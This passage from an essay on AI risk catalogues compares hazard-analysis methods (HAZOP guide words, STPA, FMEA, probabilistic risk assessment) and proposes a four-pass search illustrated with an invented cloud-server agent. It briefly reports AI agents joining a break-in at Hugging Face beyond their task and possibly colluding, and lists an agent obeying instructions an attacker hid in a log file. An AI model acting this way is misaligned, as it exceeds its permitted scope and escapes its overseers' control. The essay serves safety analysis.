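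Readers could file the Hugging Face intrusion under different categories in the repository. One of the company's employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their task. A reader who follows the first account might choose poor reliability, and one who follows the second might choose AI systems that pursue their own goals, but either could say that the repository had listed what went wrong.

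A little arithmetic shows why such a match is weak evidence. Suppose that a useful catalogue has an entry that fits 98% of incidents, and that a hopelessly vague one fits 95%. If we begin by thinking it equally likely that a catalogue is useful or vague, a match raises the probability that it is useful only from 50% to:

0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

Now suppose there is a stricter test that a useful catalogue passes for 60% of incidents and a vague one for 10%. Passing it would raise the probability to:

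0.60 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 86%

These percentages are invented, but whatever the numbers, a match is informative only to the extent that a vague catalogue would not have produced one.

### Would the entry have told a tester what to try?

A stricter test is to ask whether an entry would have told a tester what to try and what result would count as a problem. Researchers could apply it like this:

1. Take the version of the catalogue that was available before the incident.
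2. Give the nearest entry to testers who don't know about the incident, and ask them to plan tests.
3. Ask other testers to plan tests without the entry.
4. Have judges who know about the incident, but not which testers had the entry, decide which plans would have revealed the hazard.

The choice of version matters because maintainers update catalogues to reflect past incidents. The MIT AI Risk Repository now includes material based on reported incidents, so the current version should fit those incidents well. The comparison with testers who aren't given a catalogue entry matters because experienced people might plan the right test without one. Testers who haven't heard of a famous incident, such as the Hugging Face intrusion, may be hard to find, so researchers would do better to use less well-known incidents.

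Nobody seems to have run such a trial. The table instead gives a rough judgement of the three cases, which is also biased by hindsight because an entry's gaps are easier to see once the outcome is known.

| Incident | Nearest earlier entry | Would it have told a tester what to try? | Matching test before the incident | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | MIT: overreliance and unsafe use (2024) | no, though OpenAI's own Model Spec named the behaviour | none before release | untested |
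| Hugging Face, July 2026 | MIT: multi-agent risks (2025); EU Code: collusion (2025) | only in part | for hacking ability, but apparently not for collusion between separate agents | too broad, and staff did not act on warnings |
| Anthropic, disclosed July 2026 | MIT: dangerous capabilities (2024) | no | for hacking ability, but no effective check on the tests' limits | too broad, or unlisted on a strict reading |

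None of the three is clearly a hazard that nobody had thought of. This doesn't mean that such hazards are rare, because we know of these three only through developers who recognised the problems and published accounts of them, which is harder to do when a harm has no name. If uniform planting advice slowly reduced harvests, for example, people might blame the weather, and no incident database would record it.

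Compilers could use the same test to improve their entries. Instead of writing "collusion", they could suggest giving several agents separate tasks that they can't solve and watching whether they try to contact each other. This entry would pass the test for the Hugging Face intrusion because it was written with that incident in mind, so only later incidents could show whether it helps. More specific entries also make a catalogue longer. Given the laboratory results on partial lists, a compiler would do best to add only one or two varied example tests to each broad category.

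## Methods that start from a catalogue and go beyond it

Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the MIT repository listed multi-agent risks, but the entry didn't describe what testers could try. Safety engineers have several methods for using a short, general list to find specific hazards, including some that aren't on any list. They usually combine each item on the list with each part of the system they are studying. Most of these methods are older than the AI catalogues, and researchers have tried some of them on AI systems.

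### Guide words

Engineers first used HAZOP (hazard and operability study) in chemical plants in the early 1970s. A team with varied expertise divides a system into parts and lists the attributes of each part, such as the flow through a valve. It then combines each attribute with guide words such as "no", "more", "late" or "reverse", and considers what could go wrong. In an example from *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018), the team combines "valve", "flow" and "too much", and considers a valve that lets too much through.

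Suppose a developer is assessing an AI agent that manages cloud servers, which other companies rent over the internet. It starts and stops servers, installs updates and deletes storage that customers no longer use. The table applies five guide words to deletion. All the entries are invented.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| No | the agent deletes nothing | storage fills up and customers' services stop |
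| More | it deletes storage that is still in use | a customer loses its records |
| Early | it deletes an old copy before the new one is complete | the customer loses both copies |
| Late | it deletes data months after a customer asked | thieves steal data that should have been gone |
| Reverse | it restores data that it had deleted | information that a customer had promised to erase reappears |

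The MIT repository covers privacy, but that label alone is unlikely to make anyone think of an agent that undoes its own deletions. Guide words can help developers find such hazards because they describe deviations rather than harms and apply to any function. If an agent has five functions with three attributes each, applying seven guide words to every attribute produces 5 × 3 × 7 = 105 questions.

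Fifty functions would produce 1,050 questions. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists this growth as a weakness of the method, along with the lack of a systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. For example, the standard guide words did not suit automated vehicles. Researchers have since adapted HAZOP to systems with machine-learning components, as in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022).

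HAZOP also assumes that problems arise only when a system deviates from what its designers intended. A model that gives every farmer on a continent the same planting advice may be working as intended. A team could still find the hazard if it listed "variety of advice across farms" as an attribute and applied "less" to it. But the choice of attributes depends on the team's expertise, so someone would already have to suspect that variety matters.

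### Control diagrams

STPA, or system-theoretic process analysis, is better suited to accidents in which nothing breaks. Nancy Leveson, who had earlier tested independently written programs with John Knight, has developed it since 2004. It has four steps:

1. Name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going one way and feedback the other.
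3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, not to give it, or to give it at the wrong time. The dangerous cases are called unsafe control actions.
4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about, for example through missing feedback.

The diagram can include people and teams as well as software. In the cloud example, the agent might shut down a server because its feedback shows that nobody has used the server for a month. If a hospital keeps that server for emergencies, the command is unsafe even though the agent and the server both work as designed. The remedy might be to let customers tell the agent which idle servers they need.

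Qi, Dong and colleagues extended STPA to cover how developers collect data and train a model (*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, 2023). Their version, DeepSTPA, also examines the functions of a model's separate layers. They demonstrated it on an automatic emergency braking system, which has a much narrower purpose than a general-purpose model.

### STPA and FMEA on an image generator

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied STPA to a text-to-image product and compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In FMEA, analysts list the ways each function or step can fail, then score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to set priorities.

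The researchers, several of whom worked at Google, interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They showed the artists a taxonomy of harms before discussing what could go wrong, so a catalogue was one of the starting points. The first author then led both analyses at three stages:

| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
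|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The researchers compared the results with the literature and media reports, and some were new to them. Using both methods, they found that a filter meant to remove non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. Artists from those groups might then be unable to create the images they want. The MIT domain of discrimination and toxicity is broad enough to include this hazard, but a tester wouldn't know from its label to check the language filter.

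Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as the team responsible for ethical requirements sending them to the product team too late. Rismani and colleagues point out that companies generally keep such problems confidential, so the literature rarely covers them. A repository compiled from published documents is therefore likely to miss them, however many documents it includes.

The equal totals don't show that the methods are equally good. One person led both analyses, so ideas from one could have carried over to the other. Rismani and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say the lists are incomplete. They also report more than 50 failures and hazards in total, although the table adds up to 94. They don't explain how they counted, but if they reached the lower figure by merging duplicates, the two methods overlapped a lot.

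*From Silos to Systems* (2024) builds on this comparison to design PHASE, a hazard analysis for AI systems. The paper favours STPA as the more structured way to find sources of harm, including those that stem from how a company organises development. The equal totals suggest that STPA's advantage is in the kinds of hazard it finds, not the number.

### A controlled comparison

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups. Each group analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system, using a different method for each. The researchers counted safety requirements (things the software must or must not do) and did not count hazards directly.

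| Average per task | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all listed requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of the types of requirement | 40% | 63% | 70% |
| Minutes needed | 88 | 94 | 116 |

STPA took the longest but found the most requirements, both in total and per hour. Dividing the first row by the time gives about 23% of the requirements per hour with STPA, 21% with FMEA and 16% with fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner rate STPA as less efficient because it took the longest, but the extra time was worthwhile.

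The first row adds up to 100%, so either no two methods ever led to the same requirement, which is unlikely, or the researchers added the lists together without merging duplicates. We therefore can't tell how many different requirements two methods would find together, and so can't judge their joint coverage. In the second row, STPA and FMEA must have had at least a third of the types in common on average.

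Each average comes from only three group reports, and the students had little experience with safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe an earlier comparison using an aircraft's wheel brakes, in which STPA revealed hazards that a standard aerospace process had omitted, especially ones involving software and people. Leveson led that comparison herself, so it is less independent than the Stuttgart experiment.

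### Starting from what the system can do

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, estimates how likely different chains of events are and how much harm they would do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, adapted it to general-purpose AI. Their search begins with "aspects", which they divide into four kinds:

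- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, such as access to the internet
- impact domains, meaning the parts of life or nature that could suffer harm

The first three describe the system and its setting, while the fourth lets assessors work backwards from a harm. For example, an assessor might start with a failed harvest across a whole continent. This could happen if many farmers made the same mistake at once because they all took advice from the same model. Working backwards could therefore reveal the planting hazard even though each of the model's answers seemed reasonable by itself.

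The method lists hazards under each aspect, but Wisakanto and colleagues describe these as illustrations that assessors must supplement. They suggest several sources, including the MIT repository, catalogues of cyberattack techniques and new ideas from experts. Assessors then examine the aspects in three ways.

In bottleneck analysis, developers raise one aspect of the system to its highest plausible level and hold everything else constant. For example, if the cloud agent could access every customer's servers instead of just one customer's, a single mistaken command could delete thousands of companies' data.

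The assessors consider harm from an agent's incompetence, such as misreading a request and deleting the wrong files. They also consider harm from its competence, such as cutting costs very effectively by shutting down emergency servers, which is easier to miss because HAZOP focuses on deviations.

Finally, they look for aspects that are more dangerous together than apart. For combinations of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend using known threats and brainstorming, because there are too many to check one by one.

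For each scenario, the assessors estimate severity on a six-level scale and likelihood in bands that mostly differ by a factor of ten. They can split a scenario into steps and multiply the probabilities. In an invented example, an agent has a 50% chance of gaining broad access, then a 10% chance of misusing it, then a 2% chance of causing serious harm, so the overall probability is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. The final report shows the highest risk level under each group of aspects instead of an average, which could hide one alarming scenario among many reassuring ones, as may have happened with the auditors' fraud questionnaires.

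It is not yet clear how well this works. Wisakanto and colleagues report that risk experts reviewed the method and particularly liked the forward and backward analysis, but they do not describe a completed assessment of an AI system. Their workbook was an alpha version in early user testing. They also warn that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples provided, so the method could narrow the search in the same way as an ordinary catalogue.

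### A cloud agent in four passes

A developer could combine these ideas into a search with four passes. The team first looks for hazards without a list, because the laboratory experiments suggest that seeing some items can make others harder to think of. It then checks the 24 MIT subdomains, crosses pairs of them to form new scenarios, and finally records whatever fits no row. The table's entries, all invented, show what a team might write down for the cloud agent.

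| Pass | Entries |
|---|---|
| 1. No list | deletes a disk that holds a customer's only backup |
| | starts thousands of unnecessary servers and runs up a huge bill |
| | obeys an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a log file |
| | gives every customer the same settings, so one flaw stops all their services at once |
| 2. The 24 subdomains | privacy: copies one customer's data into a log that others can read |
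| | overreliance: staff forget how to restore a service by hand |
| | multi-agent risks: two agents keep undoing each other's changes |
| | environmental harm: moves work to cheaper data centres that run on coal |
| 3. Crossed subdomains | privacy and security: deletes old logs to protect privacy, including those that staff need to trace a break-in |
| | overreliance and multi-agent risks: during a power cut, many companies' agents move to the same backup site and overload it, and no one remembers how to take over |
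| 4. No row | the identical settings from the first pass |
| | a drill of the agent's emergency shutdown reaches a real customer's servers |

The second pass adds hazards from areas the team had ignored. Most of the 24 subdomains would yield no hazards for this agent, and a short note explaining why would help later reviewers.

The third pass could take much longer. The 24 subdomains form 276 pairs (24 × 23 / 2), which would take 23 hours at five minutes each. By this stage the team has entries in about six subdomains, and crossing only those would give 15 pairs and take 75 minutes. This shortcut could miss pairs of subdomains that seem irrelevant separately but matter in combination.

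In the fourth pass, two people could each file all the entries independently. If they choose different subdomains for an entry, or none, the team records it as a possible hazard outside the catalogue. For example, one person might file the identical settings under "lack of capability or robustness" while the other leaves them unfiled. This pass adds few new hazards, but it keeps the team from losing unusual ones. The shutdown drill came up in conversation during the second pass, but no one wrote it down because no subdomain mentions harm to outsiders from a test.

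A developer that recorded which pass produced each entry could also give a second team the catalogue from the start and compare how many off-list hazards each team found. Repeating this experiment on several products would help to estimate how much a catalogue reduces the search beyond it, which was an assumption in the models of several developers.

### Measures for all developers together

Several developers could each run a thorough four-pass search and still have the same blind spots. Three measures might make their searches complement each other. These are still largely proposals, though companies may have tried versions of them privately.

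Developers could divide the categories among themselves. If 12 developers each searched four of the 24 subdomains in depth, every subdomain could have two teams. If a careful team has a 70% chance of finding a given hazard, there is a 91% chance that at least one of two independent teams would find it, though the chance would be lower if the hazard was hard for both. In some software inspection experiments, teams did better when their members looked for different classes of fault, but those teams did not have competing products to protect.

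This division could only supplement each company's own search. Models differ, so a developer that left privacy to a competitor might miss a flaw that only its own model has. The EU Code also requires each signatory to do its own search.

Developers could also start from different lists. One could begin with AIAAIC's incident-based taxonomy, another with AIR 2024's policy categories and a third with the MIT repository. They could use different methods too, such as guide words for one and a control diagram for another. Deliberate variety helps in the mathematical models, but the students who inspected software as users, designers and testers did not find significantly different faults. Some lists have serious gaps, so all developers should consult the same broad catalogue at the end.

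Developers could also submit hazards they find outside the catalogue to a shared repository. This would help most with hazards that only one company has noticed. The MIT repository mainly collects published lists, so it would need a separate section for individual hazards, with a short form for describing the system, the situation in which harm might occur and a test that could reveal the hazard.

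| Method or measure | What people have tried | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP guide words | chemical plants, robots and systems with machine learning | the cloud-agent example |
| FMEA and STPA | an image generator, as a proof of concept | routine use by AI developers |
| Probabilistic risk assessment for AI | expert reviews and early user testing of the workbook | a published assessment of an AI system |
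| Four-pass search | checklists and free search, separately | the full sequence |
| Dividing categories | software inspection teams | dividing them among AI developers |
| Different starting lists | different reading instructions in software inspection | assigning lists to AI developers |
| Sharing off-list finds | recommending documents to the MIT repository | reporting single unpublished hazards |

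### Cost, comparability and confidentiality

It is reasonable to object that these methods take too much time, but the time needed depends on how deep the search goes. In Rismani and colleagues' study, the first author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of six analyses, or 60 to 72 hours in total, not counting the interviews and workshops. That is little time for a company that trains frontier models, though a full analysis of such a model would take much longer. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that their deeper assessments may be too demanding for small organisations or urgent decisions. A company short of time could do the first two passes for every product and save the rest for its most capable models.

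If developers started from different lists, their results would be harder to compare. A regulator might not know whether a company reported fewer hazards because its model is safer or because its starting list was worse. The common check at the end would solve much of this problem, since every company would report on the same 24 subdomains. Companies may file the same hazard under different subdomains, so the regulator would need to compare the descriptions as well as the headings.

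Confidentiality is a harder problem. A company may not want to reveal an internal failure, and a detailed report of a new way to misuse a model could help attackers. But developers can describe many hazards without such details. For example, the description "Safety requirements arrive after the team has built the filter" is useful to other developers and needn't identify the company. The AI Office could prepare such descriptions for signatories of the Code, since it already receives an account of how each one identifies risks. It would have to withhold the most dangerous findings from the public repository and perhaps share them only with developers that can act on them. Small companies outside that group would then remain unaware of some of the most important hazards.
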